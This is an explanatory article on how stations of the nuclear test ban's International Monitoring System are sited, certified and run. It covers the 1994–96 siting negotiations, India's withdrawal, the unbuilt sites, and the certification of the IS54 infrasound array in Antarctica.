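# How the stations of the nuclear test ban's International Monitoring System are sited, certified and run by host states

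## The treaty, its monitoring network and the duties of a host state

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions everywhere, for civilian as well as military purposes. The United Nations General Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996, and states began to sign it two weeks later. To detect violations, the treaty provides for an International Monitoring System (IMS) of 321 stations and 16 laboratories, hosted by 89 countries. The stations register the shock waves, sound and radioactive material that an explosion gives off. Most of them stand in states that the network is meant to monitor, and those states own and run them, so a government may be responsible for maintaining an instrument that could record its own violation.

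### The ban and the missing ratifications

Article I of the treaty, published in CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), obliges each party not to carry out any "nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", to prevent such explosions anywhere under its control, and to take no part in anyone else's. (The CTBTO will not formally exist until the treaty enters into force, but the body preparing for it already publishes under that name.) The ban covers nuclear explosions of any size, as CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) points out.

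The treaty is not yet in force. It takes effect 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it. These are the states that took part in the final negotiations in Geneva in 1996 and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Nine ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed, according to EARTH Magazine's *Beyond the bomb*. Russia became the ninth in November 2023, when President Vladimir Putin withdrew its ratification (Ghana News Agency, *Russia cooperating with nuclear watchdogs despite ban treaty exit*, 2024).

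Any one of the nine can prevent the treaty from entering into force, however many other states ratify. In July 2026 Tonga became the 179th state to ratify, as reported in Matangi Tonga's *Tonga ratifies Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, completing Treaty across Pacific region* (2026), but it is not an Annex 2 state. The states that have ratified may hold conferences on how to speed up the process, and they held their fourteenth in September 2025, but they cannot bring the treaty into force until every Annex 2 state has ratified.

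### The Commission, the Secretariat and the data centre

Article IV requires a verification system that already works on the day the treaty enters into force, so the network had to be built in advance. The signatory states set up the Preparatory Commission (the Commission) in November 1996. Aust, Asada and colleagues (2008), in *A New Look at the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, regard the powers it was given for this work as rather unusual. All signatory states (187 in August 2025) sit in the Commission and together decide its policy and budget.

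The Provisional Technical Secretariat (the Secretariat), the Commission's technical staff in Vienna, builds, certifies and supports the stations. It had 340 employees in July 2025, and the Commission's budget for that year was about $139 million. Budgets since 1997 total roughly $3.1 billion, and CTBTO attributes about 18% of that to installing and upgrading stations.

The International Data Centre (IDC), part of the Secretariat, receives the stations' data. Its computers search each station's data for signals and then work out which signals from different stations belong to the same event. According to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, member states receive automatic lists of events after one, four and six hours, and a bulletin that analysts have checked within two days. Evidence from airborne radioactivity comes later because the wind may take days or weeks to carry it to a station.

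Member states can obtain the raw data and the analysis. The IDC characterizes events and screens out those that look natural or non-nuclear, but the treaty leaves it to member states to judge whether a state has tested a weapon.

### What the stations detect

The network combines four technologies, and CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System* gives the number of stations for each.

- **Seismic (50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations).** These measure waves travelling through the ground, which makes them the main means of finding an underground test. Primary stations transmit continuously. Auxiliary stations transmit when the IDC asks, usually to refine its picture of an event that other stations have picked up.
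- **Hydroacoustic (11 stations).** These detect sound from explosions in the ocean. Six use underwater microphones, and five, known as T-phase stations, use seismometers on land to register ocean sound after it has reached the shore.
- **Infrasound (60 stations).** These record sound waves in the atmosphere at frequencies too low for people to hear.
- **Radionuclide (80 stations).** These sample the air for radioactive particles. Forty are also to measure radioactive noble gases, which can seep out of the ground after an underground explosion. Sixteen laboratories analyse samples from the stations.

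The seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations can locate an event and help to tell an explosion from an earthquake. They cannot reliably show that an explosion was nuclear, so the International Data Centre relies on the radionuclide stations for proof.

The system detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017, although North Korea hosts no stations. The network can thus detect explosions in a country without stations, at least when they are large enough to register beyond its borders.

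### Who owns, operates and pays for a station

Article IV of the treaty and Part I of its Protocol, the attached technical text, place the whole system under the authority of the Technical Secretariat in Vienna, the permanent successor to today's provisional one. But the state that hosts a station, or has taken responsibility for it, owns and operates it.

The data a host must transmit depend on the type of station. A primary seismic station must send uninterrupted data to the IDC, while an auxiliary station must make its data immediately available online whenever the IDC requests them. For the other technologies, the Protocol refers to "agreed procedures", which are detailed in operational manuals. Seismic data may go directly to the IDC in Vienna or through a national data centre.

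A host state must give the Secretariat access to check equipment and communication links, and must agree to changes needed to meet the technical requirements. States may not interfere with the verification system, but they keep the right to protect sensitive sites and information unrelated to the treaty.

For primary seismic, hydroacoustic, infrasound and radionuclide stations, the future organization pays for construction, operation, maintenance, physical security where needed, and data transmission. For auxiliary seismic stations, it pays to transmit and authenticate data, to upgrade stations, and to build new ones where no suitable station exists, while the host pays the ordinary running costs. A host may also pay to build or upgrade a station itself and recover the money through lower membership dues, up to half of its contribution in any year. The cases of Indonesia and Diego Garcia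 show how well this division of costs works in practice.

### What happens if a host fails

Once the treaty is in force, the IDC must immediately notify those responsible when a station's performance drops below the agreed level. If the Secretariat cannot settle the problem in consultation with the state concerned, it must inform the Executive Council, a body of 51 elected member states. When another member state raises a concern about non-compliance, the Council can ask the host to correct the problem within a set time. This requires the votes of two-thirds of all Council members, or 34 votes.

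If the host still does nothing, the full Conference of member states may restrict or suspend its rights under the treaty, but may not expel it, because Article II rules out depriving a state of membership. The Conference may also take the issue to the United Nations. The heaviest response in Article V is a recommendation by the Conference for collective measures against a state, which it can make only where a breach of the "basic obligations" may damage the treaty's purpose. Those obligations are the ban on explosions in Article I. Switching off a station would breach Article IV, and it is hard to see how that alone could meet the test for collective measures.

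A station's failure to send data would not be enough to justify an on-site inspection, and no treaty provision treats a gap in the data as evidence of a test. An inspection is only meant to clarify whether a nuclear explosion took place, and the state requesting it must rely on IMS data or its own technical information, such as satellite images.

The treaty offers two ways to fill the gap. The Director-General, who will head the permanent Secretariat, can make temporary arrangements for up to a year, renewable for another, when a station breaks down or coverage falls for some other reason. These arrangements need the Council's approval and the agreement of the "States directly affected". The treaty does not define that phrase, but it presumably includes the host, which could then refuse a substitute on its soil. Other countries can also volunteer national stations outside the IMS as "cooperating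 national facilities", if the stations pass the same certification. The IDC would use their data at a member state's request, when members are trying to clarify a suspicious event or considering an inspection.

### What binds a host before entry into force

The treaty has not yet taken effect, so no state is yet bound by the duties in Article IV and the Protocol, which fall on States Parties. There is also no Executive Council to hold a host to account or Conference to suspend its rights. As far as the treaty itself is concerned, host states share data voluntarily.

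The 1996 resolution that created the Commission tells it to supervise the "provisional operation as necessary" of the IMS and the IDC, but places no matching duty on governments to transmit data. CTBTO likewise describes the supply of data for verifying compliance as following the treaty's entry into force. When Iran's data stopped in 2002, the Commission's head, Wolfgang Hoffmann, told reporters that Iran's parliament had asked what legal obligation the country had to send any, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group.

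A host state can, however, sign a facility agreement with the Commission, in which it undertakes to operate its stations and transmit their data even before the treaty is in force. CTBTO's *Facility Agreements* lists 42 such agreements in force in 2026, out of 89 host states. China, Iran and the United States have none. Russia has had one since December 2006. Euronews (2019) reported that Russia's deputy foreign minister called handing over data "entirely voluntary". He was right about the treaty, but the facility agreement is a separate commitment. While the treaty is not in force, its remedies are not available to enforce either the agreement or Article IV.

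The Commission also has little to bargain with. CTBTO describes full access to all monitoring data as a right of every signatory, and does not make that access conditional on contributing data.

Most hosts still take part. Lassina Zerbo, a former head of the Secretariat, told EARTH Magazine that the Secretariat was operating the network "as if we were into force". The current head, Robert Floyd, said in the interview carried by Ghana News Agency that Russia was still supplying data a year after it withdrew its ratification, and had brought another station into operation.

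### From site survey to renewal

The treaty gives coordinates for each station, but the Secretariat needs a site survey to settle the exact location and the design. A contractor, usually chosen by international tender, then builds the station. The Secretariat counts it as installed once the equipment is in place and testing can begin. It certifies the station after establishing that it meets the technical specifications and delivers data as required. By then the station has tamper detectors on its equipment enclosures and digitally signs its data so that the IDC can check that the data are authentic.

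A local institution, the station operator, runs the certified station day to day, normally under a contract with the Commission. More than 130 stations needed maintenance or technical support in 2025, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The causes of lost data include equipment faults, power cuts and rodents chewing through cables, so an interruption alone is weak evidence of a host's intentions.

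After a change that significantly affects a station's performance, the Secretariat reviews the station's certification, a process called revalidation. It did this for ten stations in 2025. When equipment reaches the end of its service life, the station needs recapitalization, meaning replacement or major renovation. The Secretariat has so far postponed much of this work by making equipment last longer, but it has told member states that it cannot do so indefinitely.

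### The network at the end of 2025

The annual report gives the following position on 31 December 2025.

| Station type | Certified | Installed, not certified | Under construction | Contract under negotiation | Not started | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Primary seismic | 45 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 50 |
| Auxiliary seismic | 110 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 120 |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
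| Infrasound | 54 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 60 |
| Radionuclide | 73 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 80 |
| **All stations** | **293** | **8** | **2** | **5** | **13** | **321** |

Fourteen of the 16 laboratories were also certified, which brings the total to 307 of 337 facilities. *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* gives the same count. Noble gas monitoring is further behind, with 26 of the 40 planned systems certified.

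Certification has slowed greatly. The Secretariat certified its first facilities in 2000 and many more in the following years, but only one new station in 2025, the infrasound station IS16 in China. The conference abstract *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities* attributes the slowdown to the few remaining sites, which present the hardest logistical and political problems.

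Certified stations do not deliver all the data they should. Data availability is the share of required data that reaches the IDC in usable form, and in 2024 it averaged 97.5% for infrasound stations and 95.5% for particle measurements at radionuclide stations. It was 87.8% for primary seismic stations, 87.3% for noble gas systems, 84.5% for hydroacoustic stations and 84.1% for auxiliary seismic stations, according to CTBTO. These averages cover only certified stations, so they do not reflect gaps in the network, however large, where a host has never allowed a station to reach certification.

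## Choosing the 321 sites: the negotiations of 1994 to 1996

Scientists and diplomats drew up the station list at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that decides by consensus. They began in 1994 with the general aim of detecting nuclear explosions in any environment, and had to produce a table of names, coordinates and responsible states. Cost influenced the choice of sites as much as physics did, and every site needed a government willing to accept it.

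### A yardstick of one kiloton

In 1994 the delegations' experts compared seven ways of detecting an explosion. Four went into the IMS. The other three were satellites, optical sensors on the ground, and ground-based detectors for the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. A dedicated satellite system would have been far too expensive, and few countries had shared any experience with the optical sensors or pulse detectors. China wanted the system to include satellites and pulse detectors and to leave out infrasound, but did not prevail.

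Peter Marshall, the British seismologist who coordinated the technical talks, needed a common measure for comparing networks of different sizes and prices. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009) describes six options that Marshall's experts prepared. Four were meant to detect an explosion of 1 kiloton, the energy of 1,000 tonnes of chemical explosive. The other two were meant to detect explosions of 5 kilotons and 100 tonnes. The negotiators chose 1 kiloton.

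Some delegates worried that the nuclear powers would take the 1-kiloton design figure as permission to test below it. Marshall replied that the figure was only a practical basis for designing an affordable network, and the scientists expected the four technologies together to detect much smaller explosions. Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012), in *CTBTO*, also call it a notional figure for comparing designs. Lawrence and Galindo Arranz describe the broader aim as roughly uniform coverage of the globe.

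### The hydroacoustic network: from 20 stations to 11

A few stations can monitor most of the world's oceans because sound travels so well in them. According to the Acoustical Society of America, the physical properties of seawater create a channel that carries sound extremely long distances with little loss of energy.

States proposed their own ideas for a network, among them the United States' *Design of the CTBT hydroacoustic monitoring system* (1994), and the negotiators then gave the task to a working team. According to *The CTBT Hydroacoustic Network at 25 years*, by Lawrence, Haralabus and colleagues, the team considered a network that would only help to tell explosions from other events, but chose one that would also locate them. It decided to cover every ocean except the Arctic rather than concentrate on the Southern Ocean.

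The team also chose hydrophones (underwater microphones) connected to the shore by cable over autonomous buoys. The hydrophones would send the full recording in real time, so that analysts could examine a doubtful signal for themselves. The buoys would have sent only a description of each event from time to time, without the recorded sound. Cables cost more to install but less to run, and they were expected to provide better data with fewer gaps.

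The team's first proposal had 20 cabled stations, and the negotiators rejected it as too expensive. The next had 11, at roughly the locations now in the treaty. The negotiators accepted that number but told the team to reduce the cost again. In the version they finally approved, six stations kept their hydrophones and five became T-phase stations on steep-sided islands. The team used modelling studies to help choose the locations.

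The cheaper mix of stations performs less well. A hydrophone station has groups of three sensors, spaced about 2 km apart. Sound in water covers that distance in about 1.3 seconds, and the sensors take 250 readings a second, so the differences in arrival time show which direction a sound came from. Directions and arrival times from several stations give the location of the event. A T-phase station detects the sound only after it has struck the island's underwater slope and turned into a seismic wave, which makes the signal noisier and its direction less certain. The IDC does not use this signal to locate events, and can only match it to an event that other stations have located.

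T-phase stations also provide less information about the type of event. An underwater nuclear explosion creates a gas bubble that expands and contracts in pulses. Hydrophones record frequencies up to 100 hertz, which is high enough to capture these pulses, but T-phase stations are required to record only up to 20 hertz. Coyne and colleagues rate T-phase stations as less effective at both detecting and identifying explosions, but considerably cheaper.

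The team had thus set out to design a network that could locate explosions, but five of its 11 stations cannot contribute to that. The other six have little redundancy, and one of the two hydrophone groups at Diego Garcia stopped sending data in 2014. They are still very sensitive. According to Lawrence and colleagues, signals from North Korea's sixth test, conducted underground on land in 2017, appeared at six of the ten hydrophone groups then working. Automatic processing found the signals at two groups, and analysts found them at the other four.

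The decision to leave out the Arctic caused trouble late in 1995, when Marshall believed he had agreement on almost everything. China asked for another hydroacoustic station, north of Norway. Russia refused, and other countries did not want to reopen a network they had already settled. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, explains how Norway resolved the dispute. (Two of the three represented NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, in the talks.) Norway offered a seismic station on the island of Jan Mayen that could also pick up T-phases. The negotiators added the station to the auxiliary seismic network, and the hydroacoustic network stayed at 11 stations.

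### The seismic network: tested stations and arrays

The negotiators could draw on almost 20 years of preparation for the seismic network. A Group of Scientific Experts had met in Geneva since 1976 to work out how countries could exchange and analyse seismic data, and it ran worldwide trials in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995 to 2000. In the last trial, stations sent their data to an experimental centre near Washington, which published a list of events every day. The United States paid an estimated $30 million a year for the centre. Sixty countries were taking part by 2000, with 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations.

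This trial ran alongside the negotiations, so delegates could see which stations worked reliably and had little background noise. They chose most of the 50 primary stations from those in the trial. In southern Norway they chose NOA, the older of two good candidates, because it had the longer archive of recorded nuclear explosions. For the auxiliary network, the Group of Scientific Experts proposed 128 stations, and the negotiators agreed on 120.

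The designers also considered distance. Every point on the continents should have at least three primary stations within 20 degrees, or about 2,200 km, according to *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026). It generally takes three stations to locate an event reliably. A circle with that radius covers about 15 million square kilometres, so covering the world's 149 million square kilometres of land three times over would take at least 30 stations, even if no circle extended over the sea. Having 50 gave the designers some room for coastlines and for countries where they could not have a station.

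Thirty of the 50 primary stations are arrays, which are groups of sensors spread over an area. A seismic wave reaches the sensors at different times, so a computer shifts their recordings until the wave lines up and then adds them together. With N sensors, the signal becomes N times as large, but the background noise grows only by a factor of √N because it differs from sensor to sensor and partly cancels out. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore √N times that of a single sensor. The time shifts also show the direction of the source.

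Seismologists measure the size of an event in magnitudes, on a scale where each whole unit means a tenfold increase in the size of the wave. The gain from an array in magnitude units is therefore the base-10 logarithm of √N. A new IMS array must have at least nine sensors of the main type:

| Sensors | Improvement in signal over noise | Gain in magnitude units |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 9 | 3 times | 0.48 |
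| 16 | 4 times | 0.60 |
| 100 | 10 times | 1.00 |

Going from nine sensors to 16 adds only 0.12 units, so very large arrays are rarely worth their cost. These values are theoretical, and Kitov points out that the gain is smaller in practice, partly because combining the recordings loses some of the signal.

The best-known model of the network's coverage is a map by two NORSAR seismologists, which the US National Research Council used in a 2012 study. The map shows the smallest event that at least three primary stations would detect with 90% probability, based on the 38 stations sending data in late 2007. In the version Ringdal and colleagues reproduce, the labelled contours run from magnitude 3.2 to 3.6, which correspond on the map to explosions of 60 to 160 tonnes. The scale ends at magnitude 4.0, or 400 tonnes.

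By this estimate, a network with 12 stations missing already did better than the 1-kiloton yardstick. But the yields are approximate, because wave strength depends on the rock around the explosion. A state could also weaken the waves by testing in a large underground cavity.

### Spacing the infrasound and radionuclide stations

The experts had much less shared experience with infrasound and radionuclide monitoring. Ringdal and colleagues write that the aim was to distribute these stations reasonably evenly around the globe. Norway received one station of each kind largely because it borders ocean areas that are hard to cover.

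The infrasound stations are widely spaced. The Earth's surface measures 510 million square kilometres, so if the 60 stations were evenly spaced, each would cover 8.5 million square kilometres, about the area of Brazil. Neighbouring stations would be about 2,900 km apart, and sound from an explosion midway between two of them would take more than an hour to reach either one.

To design the radionuclide network, the experts had to predict how the weather would spread radioactive material. They wanted a network with a 90% chance of detecting a 1-kiloton explosion within 14 days, and according to Johnson they recommended 70 to 80 stations and five to ten laboratories. The treaty set the number of stations at 80 and included more laboratories than the experts had recommended.

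If the 80 stations were evenly spaced, they would be about 2,500 km apart. A steady wind of 10 metres per second carries a plume about 860 km a day, so material released midway between two stations could reach one of them in a day and a half. Actual winds change direction and may carry the plume past several stations, which helps explain why the experts allowed two weeks.

Some of the gases that the stations look for mostly decay within two weeks. Xenon-133, for example, has a half-life of 5.2 days, so only about 16% is left after 14 days. Nearly all the experts still wanted noble gas equipment, because these gases can leak from an underground explosion that releases no particles. China objected that the equipment was expensive and would only help if it was very close to the test. It preferred to sample for gases during on-site inspections. In the final bargaining, it accepted a compromise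 under which 40 of the 80 stations would measure noble gases.

Russia proposed a different way to save money, with fewer stations on the ground and three specially equipped aircraft that could fly to an area where other sensors had detected something suspicious. It argued that violations would be rare, while a full network would cost money every year, but the network in the treaty has no aircraft.

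### Finding sites that governments would accept

A scientifically suitable site also needed a government willing to host a station there. Some governments worried about the expense or did not want a station near sensitive facilities. Others were keen to have one because it would bring them into international research. By the end of the 1995 session, negotiators had largely agreed on the locations of the seismic, radionuclide and hydroacoustic stations, as the Acronym Institute reported at the time.

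In January 1996, Russia asked for additional stations at the test sites of the nuclear powers: Nevada, Lop Nor in China, Mururoa in the Pacific, and its own site at Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic. It complained that the network would monitor Novaya Zemlya more closely than Nevada. Johnson links the demand to the other nuclear powers' decision to ban even the smallest explosions, which made sensitive monitoring of the test sites more important.

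Later research gave some support to Russia's argument about Novaya Zemlya. It used four arrays in Norway and Finland and put the detection limit there at magnitude 2.0 to 2.5, more than half a unit below any contour on the global map. But only two of those arrays are primary IMS stations, so the treaty's network does not account for all of the difference.

China protested most strongly, saying that Lop Nor was already watched more closely than the average place, and refused any further increase. The United States negotiated a compromise in which no nuclear power had to accept a station at its test site. Nevada received a new primary array at Mina, 250 km from the US site, and a station in California moved to the auxiliary list. In Kazakhstan, the station at Makanchi, near the Chinese border, became a primary array, while another Kazakh station lost its primary status. This improved coverage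 of Lop Nor without China's explicit agreement and kept the total number of primary stations at 50.

The list is difficult to change. Once the treaty is in force, a simplified procedure will allow a station to move or pass to another host, but only if the states directly affected agree. Until then, the Commission can be flexible about where a station is built within a country. The treaty places Norway's infrasound station at Karasjok, but a dispute over land use prevented construction there, and the station now stands about 300 km away at Bardufoss. Finding a new host in another country is much harder, as India's case shows.

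### India's withdrawal

Earlier drafts of the treaty listed four stations in India. They were removed as a result of the dispute over which countries would have to ratify the treaty before it could take effect. On 28 May 1996 the chairman of the talks, the Dutch ambassador Jaap Ramaker, proposed a list of 37 states, each due to host a primary seismic station or a radionuclide laboratory. Supporters reasoned that agreeing to host a facility already implied some commitment to the treaty.

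India was on that list, so its offer to host stations would have made its ratification a condition for the treaty to enter into force for everyone else. India called the tactics of some nuclear powers coercive and threatened to withdraw its stations from the network. Scientists who had worked on the network's design also warned against tying the network to this dispute. On 26 June India formally asked the Conference to delete all mention of monitoring facilities on its territory.

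India's objections went well beyond the stations. It argued that a test ban alone would freeze an unequal situation in which five countries kept arsenals they had already perfected. In January 1996 it proposed that the treaty take effect only after all parties had committed to eliminating nuclear weapons within ten years. On 20 June its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, announced that India would not sign. She cited national security and said that India "cannot accept any restraint on its (nuclear) capability" while others refused to give up their weapons, as Outlook India's *In Isolation Ward Again* reported.

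India's foreign minister gave parliament a fuller explanation that August in *Statement re: Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Gujral, 1996). He said that a test ban should be the first irreversible step towards a world without nuclear weapons, with a timetable for getting there, and that it should also stop countries from improving their weapons by other means. He blamed the failure to reach consensus on the nuclear powers' wish to keep their "nuclear hegemony", and said that India would oppose any wording that directly or indirectly placed an obligation on it.

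Johnson regards the proposal of 28 May as a serious mistake because she thinks the stations could have kept India involved and perhaps brought it into the treaty over time. But a different proposal might not have been enough. Ghose had rejected the treaty six days before India withdrew the stations, citing the nuclear powers' refusal to disarm.

Withdrawing its stations did not free India from the ratification clause. On 28 June Ramaker replaced the clause's list of host states with the 44 states of Annex 2, which included India. India's stations did not return to the treaty. The negotiators kept the four entries in the treaty's tables but marked the host state, name and coordinates "to be determined". The tables are in alphabetical order, so it is easy to see that the entries were India's.

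### The sites that remain unbuilt

The four places still have no host. In a collection published by CTBTO (2026), three research fellows list them together with the facilities that have a host but do not yet exist. The list contains 19 stations and two laboratories, one in Brazil and one in China. The letters in a station's code show its type: PS for primary seismic, AS for auxiliary seismic, IS for infrasound and RN for radionuclide.

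| Host state | Seismic | Infrasound | Radionuclide |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be determined | PS20, AS39 | IS28 | RN35 |
| Pakistan | PS29 | IS38 | |
| Egypt | PS16, AS29 | | |
| Central African Republic | PS11 | IS12 | |
| Iran | | IS29 | RN36 |
| Nepal | AS68 | | |
| United States | | IS54 | |
| Brazil | | | RN12 |
| Ethiopia | | | RN25 |
| Libya | | | RN41 |
| South Africa | | | RN62 |
| United Kingdom | | | RN69 |

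The fellows date this list to 2024, but it matches the Commission's count for the end of 2025, except that the Commission lists one more infrasound station as not yet installed.

Some of these sites are hard to reach, such as those of the American and British stations in Antarctica. Pakistan's difficulty is legal and political. It voted for the treaty at the United Nations in 1996 but said it would not sign until the situation in its region allowed it. A state that has not signed can still host stations, but it must first grant the Commission legal status, tax and customs exemptions, and protection for its staff. The fellows recommend flexible facility agreements to deal with such problems. They also want the signatory states to find hosts for the four unassigned stations.

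### What the gaps cost in coverage

Nine of the 19 missing stations, counting the four that India gave up, belong to a stretch of territory from Iran to Nepal. The network still detects large explosions there. When India tested nuclear weapons on 11 May 1998, the experimental data centre in the United States detected and located the explosion without any station in India.

Two days later India announced two more explosions, of 0.5 and 0.3 kilotons, and no IMS station detected them. Ringdal and colleagues used data that NORSAR was receiving from Nilore in Pakistan to examine what a nearby station would have added. The Nilore station was not part of the IMS, but it was less than seven degrees (about 780 km) from the Indian test site.

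They made two calculations, which gave very different answers. The first estimated the smallest event that three stations would detect. Adding Nilore made no significant difference to this, because the result depends on the third-best station, not the best. The second estimated the largest explosion that could have gone unnoticed at the test site at the announced time, given what all the stations recorded. Nilore lowered this limit by about 0.4 magnitude units, which on the scale of the 2007 map means an explosion two and a half times smaller. The limit was magnitude 2.5, and they concluded that explosions as large as India had announced were unlikely to have taken place. The lack of a detection may therefore be better evidence that India's figures were too high than that the network was weak.

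The value of 0.4 units is a fair first estimate of what one primary station in India or Pakistan could add when analysts already know where and when to look. The benefit today may be smaller, because the 1998 calculation used only 11 stations and the network has grown since.

For routine detection, two missing stations can matter much more than one. If stations in India and Pakistan both recorded a test more clearly than any existing station, the best existing station would rank third and set the detection threshold, in place of the weaker station that sets it now.

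For the other networks, the spacing gives a rough idea of the effect of losing one station. In an even square grid, every point is within about 0.7 times the distance between neighbouring stations. If one station is missing, the point farthest from any station is the empty site, which is a full grid distance from the nearest one. For radionuclide stations, the longest distance would rise from about 1,800 to 2,500 km. In a wind of 10 metres per second, the plume would arrive almost a day later, thinner and with more of its xenon decayed. For infrasound stations, the longest distance would rise from about 2,100 to 2,900 km. The gap in South Asia is larger still, because the planned stations in Pakistan and Iran are missing as well as the one India withdrew.

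## Certifying a station: the infrasound array at Palmer Station, Antarctica

IS54, which was unbuilt on the research fellows' list, is now an infrasound array at Palmer Station, an American research base on Anvers Island, near the tip of the Antarctic Peninsula. It began sending data to Vienna in March 2026, and the Secretariat certified it on 5 October, according to University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* (2026). It is the last of the 39 facilities that the treaty assigns to the United States. No other country has as many, although the United States has not ratified the treaty and has no facility agreement.

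### From Siple Station to Palmer

The treaty places IS54 at Siple Station, in the interior of West Antarctica, and an older CTBTO list still gives that location. Palmer is about 1,400 km from the treaty's coordinates. Few stations have moved that far. Marty (2019), in *The IMS Infrasound Network*, counts 11 infrasound stations that had moved more than 100 km by 2017, two of them by about 1,500 km. Stations usually moved because nobody could find a site near the original coordinates where a station would work well and last.

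Before a station is built, the host state proposes several sites. The Secretariat surveys them and approves the position of every sensor. If the chosen site lies outside the treaty's coordinates, the Commission also has to approve the change.

The survey for an infrasound station is mainly a search for shelter from the wind, because turbulence near the ground causes pressure changes that can hide the signal of a distant explosion. Marty, an engineer at the Secretariat, considers dense forest the best location and writes that even small bushes help. Palmer has neither, and in April 2026, the month after data began to arrive, Palmer Station (2026) recorded gusts of about 30 knots or more on 22 days, with a peak of 67 knots (124 km/h). The site should also be far from constant sources of infrasound, but a glacier behind the base regularly drops ice into the sea, and the sensors detect this.

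Palmer already hosted a radionuclide station and an auxiliary seismic station, so it had staff and a link to Vienna. IS54 still took a long time to arrange. In 2017 Marty listed it among five infrasound stations on hold because of land, security or political issues, but did not say which applied to Palmer.

### Building the array in 20 days

IS54 has four array elements, each with its own sensor, power supply and digitizer. A central recording facility at the base collects the data and sends them to the IDC. As in a seismic array, differences in arrival time show the direction of the source.

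At each element, hoses spread over the ground reduce wind noise. Each element has four hubs with 24 hoses per hub, for a total of 384 hoses at the station. The hoses let in air at many points, so the sensor measures the average pressure across them. Pressure changes from gusts differ from point to point and partly cancel out in the average. A 1-hertz infrasound wave is about 340 metres long, so it changes the pressure at all the points almost simultaneously, and the averaging hardly weakens it.

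If each of an element's 96 hoses had one inlet and the wind noise at each inlet were independent, averaging would reduce the noise by a factor of √96, or about ten, which is 20 decibels. According to Marty, such systems reduce noise by tens of decibels in strong wind.

Supplying power was harder. Marty attributes half of the infrasound network's total downtime to power problems, and generator fuel is hard to resupply at Palmer. The station's operator, the Wilson Alaska Technical Center at the University of Alaska Fairbanks, therefore chose solar panels and batteries, which meant its engineers had to run the station on half the power that other IMS sites use. Palmer lies just north of the Antarctic Circle, where the midday sun in late June rises less than two degrees above the horizon, so the batteries must power the station through weeks with very little sunlight.

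The operator shipped about 8 tons of equipment, including 3.2 tonnes of batteries, to the Falkland Islands and on to Palmer in a small cargo vessel. (One of the operator's engineers gives a much higher figure of 30,000 pounds, or 13.6 tonnes, in CTBTO's *US nears IMS completion with Antarctic infrasound station*.) Two engineers unloaded it in January 2026. The installation team, four people from the operator and one engineer from the Secretariat, followed on a 24-metre sailing boat from Ushuaia, Argentina, and arrived on 13 February.

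In Vinson of Antarctica's *Hello, Station Calling*, a member of the boat's crew describes the work. The team carried 30-kilogram batteries over rocks by hand, in one case to an element a kilometre uphill from the base. Two other elements were across an inlet that sometimes filled with ice. Unsure where to place the fourth element, the team moved its site three times. At each element, the team levelled the rock, installed a protective vault for the equipment, and connected the hoses, power and communications.

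As the elements came online, the team noted when ice fell from the glacier and looked for the matching spike in the data. The team finished in 20 days and kept watching the data for gaps as the boat left. IS54 now counted as installed, but certification still required evidence that it met the technical requirements and could keep working.

### What the Secretariat requires of a waveform station

Seismic, infrasound and hydroacoustic stations are called waveform stations because they record waves. Experts from the signatory states drew up minimum requirements for them in CTBTO's *Report of Working Group B to the Second Session* (1997), and Coyne and colleagues gave the same values in 2012. The table shows the main requirements, with separate columns for hydrophone and T-phase stations.

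| Requirement | Seismic | Infrasound | Hydrophone | T-phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of sensors | 1 three-component sensor, or 9 vertical sensors plus three-component equipment for a new array | 4 | 1 working and 2 backups per cable | 1 vertical sensor |
| Frequency band | 0.02–16 Hz | 0.02–4 Hz | 1–100 Hz | 0.5–20 Hz |
| Readings per second | 40 (4 for long-period sensors) | 10 | 240 | 50 |
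| Maximum noise | Sensor: 10 dB below the lowest ground noise at the site | Sensor: 18 dB below the lowest acoustic noise | System: 10 dB below a standard curve for a quiet deep ocean | As for seismic |
| Calibration tolerance | 5% in amplitude, 5° in phase | 5% in amplitude | 1 dB in amplitude (about 12%) | As for seismic |
| Timing accuracy | 10 ms, and 1 ms between array elements | 1 ms | 10 ms | 10 ms |
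| Maximum delay in transmission | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Data availability | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

A three-component sensor measures movement in three perpendicular directions. The delay limit applies to stations that transmit continuously, so an auxiliary seismic station has to meet it only after the IDC has asked for data.

The sampling rates follow from the frequency bands. An instrument must take more than two readings per cycle to record a wave correctly, so a hydrophone that covers frequencies up to 100 hertz needs more than 200 readings a second. The requirement of 240 leaves a margin of 20%, and the margin for the other types is 25%.

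The noise limits ensure that the instrument's own noise does not hide a weak signal. Ten decibels below the ground noise is one-tenth of its power. Such a low level is difficult to measure directly because even a quiet site is never completely still. *Technical Requirements to Signal Detection at Seismic Stations*, by Szekely, Starovoit and colleagues, explains how the Secretariat gets around this by placing two seismometers side by side on the same pillar.

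Both instruments record the same ground motion, with power X, but each adds its own noise, with power N. After correcting for differences in how the instruments respond, analysts calculate how closely the two recordings match. This value, the coherence γ, is

γ = X / (X + N), and therefore N = X(1/γ − 1).

For the noise to be at most one-tenth of the ground motion, γ must be at least 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The method assumes that the two instruments are equally noisy and that their noise is unrelated.

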